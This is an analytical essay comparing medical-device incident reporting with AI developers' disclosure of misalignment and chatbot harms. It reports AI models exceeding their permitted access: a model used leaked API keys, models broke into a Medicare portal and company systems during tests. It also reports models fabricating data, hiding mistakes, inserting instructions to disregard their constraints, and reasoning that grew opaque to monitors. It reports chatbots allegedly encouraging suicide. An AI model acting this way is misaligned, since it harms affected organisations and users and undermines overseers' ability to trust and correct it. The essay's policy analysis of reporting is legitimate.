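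On 16 September OpenAI promised more systematic reporting. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment (cases in which a model doesn't follow human values and safety goals). OpenAI published six reports with it, on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. It also began a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Device makers need a similar internal process because the law treats a company as knowing whatever any of its employees knows.

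*"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the reports. In one case, a model answering questions about earnings figures searched public code for leaked API keys, which work like passwords for online services. It used one, and when it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. In another, a model in training added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI also found 27 cases in which a model had inserted unauthorised instructions into its own summaries of its work, including some to disregard its constraints.

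All six reports concern unreleased research models or training runs. Device vigilance wouldn't require such reports, because it applies to products already on the market; a pump company that published its prototypes' faults like this would be unusually open.

However, none of the six is about a person who used ChatGPT. The framework could extend to such cases, since OpenAI said during its preparation that it would cover incidents in deployment as well as training, according to Fortune (2026). If ChatGPT encouraged Bowen Wan to keep to a dangerous schedule despite her concerns, as her parents allege, that might well count as misalignment. But OpenAI would decide how to classify it, and might instead treat it as a factual error about a drug or as a user's own decision.

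A company can also disclose only what it detects. OpenAI said it was monitoring everything done by Astra, the model family it was introducing that month, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Yet Fortune reports that in OpenAI's own tests Astra's chain of thought had become substantially less revealing about possible misbehaviour. If OpenAI publishes fewer reports next year, it may be because its models are behaving better or because its monitors are missing more. Device regulators have the same difficulty interpreting a decline in reports of a fault.

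### What OpenAI wants the law to require

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover the recent incidents. He considers voluntary disclosure too limited and wants legislators to expand those laws.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 9 September 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer calls the company's framework a start that could inform federal rules. He wants the law to require "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model gets around another organisation's security controls during development or evaluation and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

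That proposal would protect organisations that an agent breaks into, but not someone injured by a conversation with a released chatbot. Lehane also supports federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but says OpenAI is still working out which ones. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, already provides part of the answer by setting deadlines for reporting deaths and serious harm to health. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes this point in response to OpenAI's complaint that nobody has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. But it concedes that OpenAI has identified a real gap, because the Code's categories don't clearly cover misbehaviour that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm.

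### The Medicare portal

When Lehane called for prompt notice, OpenAI had known for more than three weeks that its models had got into Australian government websites, and it had not told the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the dates, drawing on The Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI model gets into the Medicare statistics service during training and evaluation |
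| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the service |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

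According to the five-paragraph email, the model had found a way to use the public reporting page to make the server run its instructions without a password. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Albanese pointed out that OpenAI had notified the government 84 days after the breach. For about eight weeks of that time, by OpenAI's account, the company did not know about it. From when the company became aware, which is how device law counts, OpenAI took just under a month. It would narrowly have met the American 30-day deadline for device reports but missed the EU's 15-day deadline for the less grave incidents, and the five days that the Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. (The Code requires a report to the EU's AI Office, not to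 Australia.)

The eight weeks before OpenAI noticed may matter more than the four weeks after. The company had the evidence in its own records but didn't find it until a different break-in gave it a reason to look. Similarly, Becton Dickinson discovered reportable events in its old service records after an FDA inspection. A duty to search records regularly might have helped in both cases, while a shorter reporting deadline would not have.

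OpenAI said the remaining delay was because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. Under device law, that wouldn't excuse a missed deadline. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for both the unauthorised access and the response, and the company acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the company conceded that it had botched the handling of the incident when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

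The choice of inbox is harder to excuse. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), published a year earlier, describes how the company tells software makers about security flaws in their products, so it had some practice in contacting the right people. It also had better contacts in Canberra. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

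The Australian government was also slow. Twelve days passed between OpenAI's email and the agency's first request for details, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found further signs of delay in officials' emails and texts. An American device maker reports to the FDA, which has a form for these reports and staff to read them. OpenAI had no equivalent place to report in Australia. A legal deadline would have made the company write sooner, but its email could still have gone to an inbox that someone checked once a day.

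### The Gemini break-ins

Google's model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

This delay is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because it measures when the public heard, and the three companies or the authorities may have known earlier. Device law doesn't usually require a manufacturer to announce each incident, although in the US its report later appears in MAUDE whether or not a journalist has asked about it. The Gemini case is therefore better evidence of how much the public depended on one newspaper than of Google's speed.

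These cases don't establish one or two months as the typical delay. They became known because they were embarrassing enough to attract reporters, and a company that promptly told an affected business about a minor intrusion would probably not have made the news.

### What OpenAI knew about a user

In February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities to the suspect (Fortune, 2026).

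In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI described its system for detecting people who open a new account after it has closed their old one for breaking its rules on violence. The system missed the suspect's second account. OpenAI found that account only after the suspect's name became public, and then shared it with the police. The letter implies that OpenAI had closed the first account before the attack. OpenAI promised to improve its detection of people who return after a closure, and said it would direct users to helplines in their own country or region.

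A duty modelled on device vigilance would probably not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because it would have required a report to a regulator only afterwards. Someone needed to call the police beforehand. Deciding when to do that raises hard questions about privacy and false alarms, which device makers rarely face because patients do not tell a device such as a pump what they plan to do. But the case shows that a developer can hold evidence of danger that no one outside the company has. A regulator investigating afterwards would want to know what OpenAI's systems had detected, who had reviewed it, and why they had not called the police. Under the present arrangements, OpenAI decided how much of this to reveal.

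OpenAI also uses AI models to look for less obvious problems, according to its alignment research blog. The models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, and judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behavior.

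This is active surveillance, and few device makers could do anything like it. An infusion pump's log, for example, doesn't record how the patient felt. But the method depends on the user becoming unhappy during the conversation. It might miss someone who follows a bad dosing schedule without complaint, and the worst consequences may come after the last message. It is also a research method for improving the product, and OpenAI doesn't have to tell a regulator about the individual cases it finds.

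### Databases built from news reports

Outsiders have tried to fill some of the gaps. Volunteers and editors assemble the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, largely from press coverage. It had passed a thousand incidents by early 2026, after several years, while the FDA receives more than 5,000 device reports on an average day. These counts can't show whether devices are more dangerous than AI systems, because only device makers have a general duty to report.

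The OECD runs a similar monitor, which scans the news and uses AI to sort events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), concerns a reorganisation at OpenAI. The monitor classifies it as a hazard because, according to the AI-generated explanation, losing a safety team could make future harm more likely. Such hazards are reasonable to track, but they are a much broader category than adverse events in device vigilance, so the number of entries is not a measure of injuries.

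Reliance on the press affects which harms these databases contain. A hacked government portal or a school shooting will appear. A death at home will usually appear only if the family finds the conversations and then talks to a lawyer or a reporter. Until Wan's parents sued, there was probably little public information about her death. Milder harms, such as a week of illness after bad advice about a medicine, may never appear. MAUDE also misses many events, but a nurse can report an overheated blanket to it without any press coverage.

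Some databases provide more context than MAUDE. A press article may describe the user's history and quote the conversation at length, whereas many MAUDE reports lack even the date of the event. This detail helps readers understand a single case, but not estimate how common such cases are.

### The two records compared

| | Device makers | AI developers | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timeliness** | Fixed deadlines; about 16% of US manufacturer reports with usable dates were late | No legal deadline for most of these disclosures; known delays of one to two months | Device makers have the clearer standard, but nobody can calculate a rate for AI |
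| **Completeness** | Millions of reports, many lacking basic facts; many events go unreported | Detailed accounts of a few incidents, almost none about injured users | Device makers on coverage, AI developers on detail |
| **Who decides what is reportable** | The manufacturer, applying a legal test and keeping a file that inspectors can read | Mostly the developer, applying its own policy | Device makers |
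| **Denominators** | Missing from MAUDE; estimated in EU safety reports | Developers can count users and conversations, and publish some totals | AI developers |
| **Public access** | Individual reports in the US; mainly safety notices in Europe | Company web pages, plus databases drawn from the press | US device makers |
| **Enforcement** | Inspections and warning letters; regulators rarely order recalls | Mainly publicity, political pressure and lawsuits | Device makers |

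The device regime's main advantage is that failing to report is itself a violation. The FDA could send the warming-blanket maker a warning letter without first proving that the blanket was defective. Australian ministers could complain about OpenAI's delay and summon its executives, but they had no AI reporting deadline to enforce. They now plan to create one. Companies have made other promises, such as a White House accord in September in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others agreed to several layers of controls and audits. Those promises may improve safety, but they don't provide reports to the families of injured users.

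Device law has less of an advantage when it comes to who decides what to report. The Philips foam case suggests that a company can still apply a legal test too leniently to itself. Device law does, however, add a complaint file that an inspector can check later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents, which suggests that the company already has some of the processes it would need. It would also have to apply them to ordinary users' complaints and let a regulator read the results.

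AI developers' clearest advantage over device makers is that they know more about how people use their product. A pump maker may know how many pumps it has sold but not how often a hospital uses them. OpenAI can count conversations and, with some effort, estimate how many are about medicines. It doesn't know how many people were harmed, because users seldom report back that they followed the advice and ended up in hospital. Device regulators tend to have many reports of harm but no count of uses. If developers had to receive and file reports from families and doctors, they could calculate rates of harm that the FDA usually can't, though under-reporting would still make those rates too low.

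Nobody knows what share of the deaths linked to chatbots developers hear about, so it is unclear whether they miss more than device makers do. Developers also can't be ranked by how many incidents they disclose, because one that disclosed nothing would look safer. OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than most of its competitors, partly because it has had some very public failures and partly because it now publishes cases that nobody outside would have discovered. Device makers have a similar incentive to keep quiet, but their competitors have the same duty to report, and an inspector may eventually read the complaints.

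## Which chatbot events would have to be reported?

If a legislature copied the American device rules into a chatbot law, developers would have to report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred. The rules on death and injury would carry over fairly well, but the malfunction rule would be harder to apply because a chatbot has no agreed specification. The law would also have to say what developers should do with automatically flagged conversations, since ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning far too often for a regulator to receive a report each time.

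### Deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint used selected portions of his chats that need more context.

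Under a device-style rule, OpenAI would have had to report this death even if its account is right, because a reasonable suspicion is enough. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, just as a pump maker must report an overdose even if the patient was already ill. OpenAI also blamed Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT and pointed to terms that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. That defence may matter in court, but device makers must also report events that involve user error.

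Bowen Wan's death would also qualify if her parents' account is accurate. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her epilepsy drug. If a chatbot advises someone to stop a drug and they then die from the disease the drug was controlling, that is enough to suspect that the advice contributed to the death.

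A death does not qualify just because the person used a chatbot. Suppose a man asks Gemini to plan a holiday and has a fatal heart attack the next day. Such coincidences must be common. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If three in every 1,000 of them die each year, about 52,000 die in an average week.

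The case of Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, is more debatable. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A chatbot that answers someone in that position kindly and suggests professional help may still contribute to their death by making it easier to tell nobody else, or it may be the only thing encouraging them to get help. A developer could reasonably argue that there is nothing to report. But a regulator that received 50 such reports might learn whether chatbots tend to replace other confidants, so the law should probably require reporting.

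The eight deaths in the Tumbler Ridge shooting would be reportable if the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT suggested that it had encouraged the attack or helped to plan it, and if the law covered victims other than the user. The fact that the suspect had ChatGPT accounts wouldn't be enough on its own.

### Serious injuries

A suicide attempt that put someone in intensive care would meet the device definition of a serious injury. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If the attempt endangered him, OpenAI would have to report it under device rules.

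Many people have had bad experiences with chatbots that fall well short of the device definition. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes users whose delusions a chatbot affirmed. Someone who waits for an imaginary soulmate may feel humiliated and heartbroken, but the definition would exclude her case unless she also becomes seriously ill.

Emotional dependence is the hardest kind of harm to classify. A student might talk to Claude for six hours a day, stop seeing his friends and drop out of university. He has no physical injury, and he may have been withdrawing from people before he started using Claude. Dependence also tends to occur alongside other problems. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports that, in a study of the chat logs of 19 people reporting psychological harm, most of those with delusions believed their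 chatbot was sentient and had formed a strong bond with it.

The EU's Code of Practice explicitly covers serious harm to mental health, while the American device definition is better suited to bodily injuries. A chatbot law could make the American test more workable by listing psychiatric hospital admission as a serious injury. The student's case would then be reportable if he were hospitalized with severe depression. This rule would exclude a lot of misery, but developers could apply it without having to judge whether a user's attachment was excessive.

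### Malfunctions that hurt nobody

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025) describes a test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to ten popular chatbots. Several urged the "boy" to kill himself, and one suggested that he kill his parents as well. Nobody was hurt, just as nobody was hurt when the Oregon engineer ran a pump with no patient attached. But the same answers could lead a real child to kill himself or his parents, so they should clearly count as reportable malfunctions.

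It is also fairly easy to recognise when a safety feature doesn't work as promised. OpenAI says that parents who use its parental controls receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. If a teenager discusses suicide and the promised alert never goes out, the product has failed much like a heart monitor whose alarm doesn't sound. This may already have happened, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

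If ChatGPT gives the wrong date for a battle in a homework answer, the mistake is unlikely to injure anyone. Help with violence is often harder to classify. Suppose a man spends weeks complaining bitterly to a chatbot about his former partner, then asks it to help him find her new address, and it does. He may want to return her post or to hurt her. Finding an address is ordinary help, and whether the chatbot failed depends on how much it should have inferred from the earlier conversations.

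The word "likely" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the risk to one user or to all users together. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people the same bad advice about a medicine, and the advice kills one in 100,000 of those who receive it. It is very unlikely to kill any particular user, but we would expect ten deaths. The same calculation applies to pumps, but on a much smaller scale. The legal test for chatbots should be whether serious harm is likely across everyone who might get the answer.

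### Could a developer's own rules serve as the specification?

Device law defines a malfunction partly by the device's intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that the way people use chatbots also complicates the idea of "postmarket performance".

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes additions to these rules that cover several of the harms discussed here. The model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A chatbot that told a frightened user that aircraft really were stealing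 his thoughts would break these rules, so a regulator could call that answer a malfunction.

OpenAI already tests its models against detailed guides to good and bad answers. Automated graders rated an October 2025 version of GPT-5 as compliant in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But a company that can count departures from its rules in a test could also report the dangerous ones it finds in real conversations.

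Graders would sometimes disagree about what counts as a departure. Mental health clinicians who judged the same answers for OpenAI agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two engineers measuring the flow from a pump would agree much more often. The clinicians' disagreements are probably mostly about borderline answers, so they are a bigger problem for counting every failure than for recognising the worst ones.

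The rules themselves may also be flawed. Edelson PC alleges that the Model Spec in force when OpenAI launched GPT-4o required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. It also alleges that OpenAI weakened its instructions in February 2025 by removing suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. If so, ChatGPT could have followed its rules and still given a dangerous answer. The death and injury triggers would cover any resulting death or injury, since device makers must report harm caused by poor design. A malfunction trigger based only on the company's rules would miss a dangerous answer that had not yet hurt anyone.

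Making the Model Spec legally binding would give OpenAI a reason to make it vaguer, because a company that promised less would have fewer malfunctions to report. The law could limit this by listing a few answers that count as malfunctions whatever the developer's rules say. These would include encouraging a user to die, telling someone to stop an essential medicine without seeing a doctor, and helping with a stated plan to attack someone. The developer's own rules could define further malfunctions.

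### When does the developer become aware?

American device law treats a company as aware of an event once any employee knows of it, so a complaint from a user or relative would normally be enough. If Wan's parents had emailed her conversations to OpenAI's customer support, the 30-day reporting period would have started when an employee read the email. But a chatbot may answer a support email without any employee seeing it, so a law for AI developers should start the reporting period when the complaint arrives.

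A lawsuit is even clearer evidence of awareness, but it often comes late. The Raines sued on 26 August 2025. If OpenAI first learned of their son's death that day, it would have had until 25 September to report it, more than five months after he died. Edelson PC says that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if his family had not searched his devices. Some suits may also describe no individual event that a developer could report, because a complaint about a company's general practices need not identify anyone who was injured. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October.

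Automatic flags could give the developer much earlier notice. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint says that in March the system correctly recognised injuries in photographs he had uploaded. An employee who saw those photographs would have had good reason to suspect a serious injury weeks before he died. But the system allegedly gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to the last image he sent, on the day of his death.

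Most flags indicate that a user is in distress, which is different from evidence that the chatbot has hurt the user. They are also often wrong. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so

$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350 + 9{,}985} \approx 12\%$$

of its flags would be right. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the real cases.

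If the reporting period started only when an employee read a flagged conversation, developers could avoid reporting by reading fewer flagged conversations. They may not be reading many now. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A better rule would require developers to review the most alarming flags within a few days, and to report only if the review found a possible death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction. In Raine's case, the photographs from March should have led to a review even if the earlier messages had not.

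### How many reports would there be?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* uses a base of 800 million weekly users to convert these shares into about 1.2 million people with signs of possible suicidal planning and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

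Device manufacturers sent the FDA roughly 25,500 reports a week during the period Everhart and colleagues studied. If OpenAI had sent a regulator one report a week for each user with signs of suicidal planning, it would have sent 47 times as many. ChatGPT has since grown to nearly a billion weekly users, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

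| ChatGPT's weekly users | Users with signs of suicidal planning, at 0.15% | Multiple of the FDA's weekly manufacturer reports, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 million | 47 |
| 900 million (February 2026) | 1.35 million | 53 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 million | 59 |

The newer rows assume that the share has stayed at 0.15%, although OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. At GAO's figure of two to four million device reports a year, 1.35 million chatbot reports a week would be 18 to 35 times the FDA's workload, though that workload has probably grown since. If each chatbot report took ten minutes to read, a regulator would need more than 5,600 full-time staff just to read the reports about one kind of distress from one company.

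However, a device-style law wouldn't require most of these reports. A pump maker doesn't report every patient in pain, and a person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may have had them for years and may get a helpful answer. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 1.35 million people comes to serious harm that ChatGPT may have contributed to, and OpenAI hears about a tenth of those cases. It would then file 135 reports a week. Both fractions are guesses, but even ten times as many reports would be about 5% of the number manufacturers sent the FDA.

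### Different reports for different events

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events and that reports of lesser harms be voluntary. They warn that broad or ambiguous requirements could discourage reporting or overwhelm the system with poor data. The volume figures support their recommendation, as long as "severe" includes the death of one user. But voluntary reporting seems too weak for less serious harms, because a developer that reported many delusions would look worse than one that reported none.

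Summary reports would suit harms that are common and already well understood. Every three months, a developer could estimate how often each version of its model affirmed a delusion or encouraged a user to rely on it instead of other people, and report those estimates. The developer would still report deaths and serious injuries one by one. The summaries would have to be public, or as much information could be hidden as under the FDA's old summary programme for devices.

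Developers could also file a trend report when one of these rates rises. Under European device law, the increase must be statistically significant, but that test would be nearly useless for a product as large as ChatGPT because almost every change would pass it, including the effect of a school holiday or a sad news story. If 1.35 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, random variation would be around $\sqrt{1{,}350{,}000} \approx 1{,}160$ under the simple Poisson model used earlier for pump alarms. A 1% rise, or 13,500 users, would be more than 11 times that. The law should set a minimum increase, such as 20%, and apply it mainly to the rate of bad answers, which the developer controls. OpenAI says that an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, so it could presumably detect a large rise as well. It would have to use the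 same detector for both periods, because it warns that its figures may not be comparable over time.

*Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on chatbots and mental health, proposes a new category for such harms, the digital adverse event, which it defines as an unintended negative cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric outcome "temporally associated" with using a digital system, particularly a chatbot. The paper would classify each event by type of harm, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features. It rejects the label "AI-induced psychosis" as too narrow and as implying a causal link that the evidence doesn't yet support.

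This definition is much too broad to serve as a trigger for mandatory reports. It would cover a user who felt lonely after an evening with ChatGPT, even if he had felt just as lonely beforehand. It is also too narrow, because a fatal seizure after a bad dosing schedule is not a psychological outcome, although the user's over-reliance on the chatbot might be. The five-part classification would be more useful on the reporting form, where reporters could use it to record that one person had both a delusion and a strong attachment to the chatbot.

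| Chatbot event | Suitable report |
|---|---|
| A death or serious injury that the chatbot may have contributed to | An individual report with a fixed deadline |
| The chatbot encourages suicide or violence, but nobody is hurt | An individual report the first time a model version does it, then summaries |
| The chatbot affirms delusions or encourages dependence, without serious injury | A public summary every three months |
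| The rate of dangerous answers rises sharply | A trend report |
| A user mentions suicidal thoughts and the chatbot responds well | None |

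## Can anyone tell whether a chatbot caused the harm?

Investigators can rarely tell with confidence whether a chatbot caused the harm in a single case. A psychiatrist who reads the whole conversation may be able to show that the chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. Device vigilance can start without that answer, because the regulator looks for patterns across many reports. Regulators can judge cases one by one, compare reports, or calculate rates of harm. Only rates show how common a harm is, and calculating them for chatbots requires data that developers mostly keep to themselves.

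### Judging a single case

Drug-safety specialists often use the Naranjo scale, a ten-question checklist from 1981. It gives two points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, one if the patient improved after stopping it, and two if the reaction came back when the patient resumed it. It adds two more points if nothing else could explain the reaction and subtracts one if something else could. A total of five to eight makes the drug a "probable" cause, and nine or more a "definite" one.

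*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose case comes close to testing this method. She developed delusions while using a chatbot intensively, and it assured her that she wasn't crazy. The delusions went away after she entered hospital and took antipsychotic medication, then returned three months later. If her hospital stay interrupted her chatbot use, her case gets all five points for timing, stopping and resuming. But she had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. *You're Not Crazy* reports that before the relapse she stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, while continuing to use chatbots. These other possible causes take off one point, leaving four, which makes the chatbot only a "possible" cause on these questions. Even four is generous, because the points for stopping and resuming assume that nothing else changed.

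Long nights with a chatbot might bring on psychosis, but someone becoming psychotic might also stay up all night talking to a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who wrote up the case, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

Sometimes another cause is obvious. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes the mania of a man in his 30s to drugs. The chatbot still appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it may have made the episode worse. Under a device-style rule, that possibility would be enough for a report.

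The timing question works badly for chatbots. A drug has a first dose, whereas Bowen Wan had used ChatGPT for about three years before she died. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes users who drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Stopping and resuming use is no help as a test if the user has died. Investigators also can't repeat the test with the same product once the developer has withdrawn the model, and sending a recovering patient back to a chatbot to see what happens would be unethical.

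Chatbot cases do have one advantage over drug cases, which is the transcript. If Wan's pharmacy records and leftover pills matched a schedule in her conversations, an assessor could be fairly sure that she had followed ChatGPT's advice. Whether the lower dose killed her would be a separate medical question, since sudden unexpected death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medicine as prescribed. Most chatbot cases require judging both why the user acted and what effect the action had.

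### Comparing reports with one another

Disproportionality analysis is a way to look for patterns without knowing how many people use a product. The analyst checks whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it. Suppose a regulator has received 7,000 reports about chatbots:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot A** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
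| **All other chatbots** | 120 | 5,880 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

$$\frac{60/1{,}000}{120/6{,}000} = \frac{6\%}{2\%} = 3.$$

Drug regulators commonly look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test rules out chance. Chatbot A's ratio of 3 may arise because its users complain less about everything else, so it does not mean that they are three times as likely to become delusional.

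Publicity can produce the same ratio. If 40 of the 60 reports arrived because a newspaper had run a series on chatbot A and delusions, the ratio without them would be about 1. The method would also miss a fault that all chatbots share. If every model flatters its users, delusions will make up a similar share of the reports about each one. The comparison also needs plenty of reports about other problems, which a law limited to deaths and serious injuries would not supply. The method would probably be most useful for comparing versions of one developer's model, because both sets of reports would come from the same users through the same complaints form.

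Press coverage is a poor substitute for such reports. Chung, Bernier and Hudon, in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected 71 news articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the articles that gave both age and severity, 19 of 21 about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. A careless analyst could turn this into a ratio of 1.9 and conclude that chatbots are especially deadly for children. But these are counts of articles, so a boy whose death made ten newspapers would count ten times. (The paper's abstract calls 61 of the articles "cases", although there were only 36 cases in all.)

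The articles also gave little of the evidence that a causality assessment needs. Only four of the 71 mentioned other possible explanations, and among the 61 with full coding, only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. More than half relied on chat logs or screenshots. The researchers recorded legal action for 45 articles, and 42 of those featured lawsuits, which suggests that a case often reached the press because somebody had sued.

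### The deaths that would have happened anyway

About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. For a chatbot with a billion users, the expected number of suicides among them is

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 90{,}000$$

a year, or about 1,700 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

This is a rough figure. It assumes that users die by suicide at the world's average rate, although they differ from the world's population in age, sex and country. At the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, the total would be 140,000. The estimate also assumes that the billion weekly users are a fixed group, although some leave and others join. And the world rate of 9 per 100,000 already includes whatever effect chatbots have had, good or bad.

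If each of these people opened the chatbot on three randomly chosen days a week, 71% of them, or about 64,000 people a year, would have used it on at least one of the last two days of their lives. Twenty of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed placed the outcome within 48 hours of chatbot use, but that timing would be quite ordinary for a regular user. The content of the chatbot's messages is much better evidence of whether it caused the harm than their timing is.

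If deaths follow the Poisson model used earlier for pump alarms, a study that tests at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an excess of about $2.8\sqrt{E}$ deaths, where $E$ is the expected number.

| People followed for one year | Expected suicides | Excess a study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| 10 million | 900 | 84 (9%) |
| 100 million | 9,000 | 266 (3%) |
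| 1 billion | 90,000 | 840 (0.9%) |

The encouraging result in the last row depends on having a record of every user's death and an exact background rate. If that rate could be anywhere from 8 to 10 per 100,000, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from 80,000 to 100,000, and 5,000 deaths caused by the chatbot could go undetected. Comparing users with non-users would not solve this, because people who are already lonely or ill may be more likely to use a chatbot.

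Randomly assigning users to the old or new version of a chatbot would be better. Suppose a developer gives an update to 50 million randomly chosen users and leaves another 50 million on the old version for a month. About 375 people in each group would die by suicide during that month, and a study would probably detect a difference of 77 deaths, or 20%. Over a year, it could detect a difference of about 6%. Developers could do this as part of a gradual release, but somebody would have to match accounts to death records.

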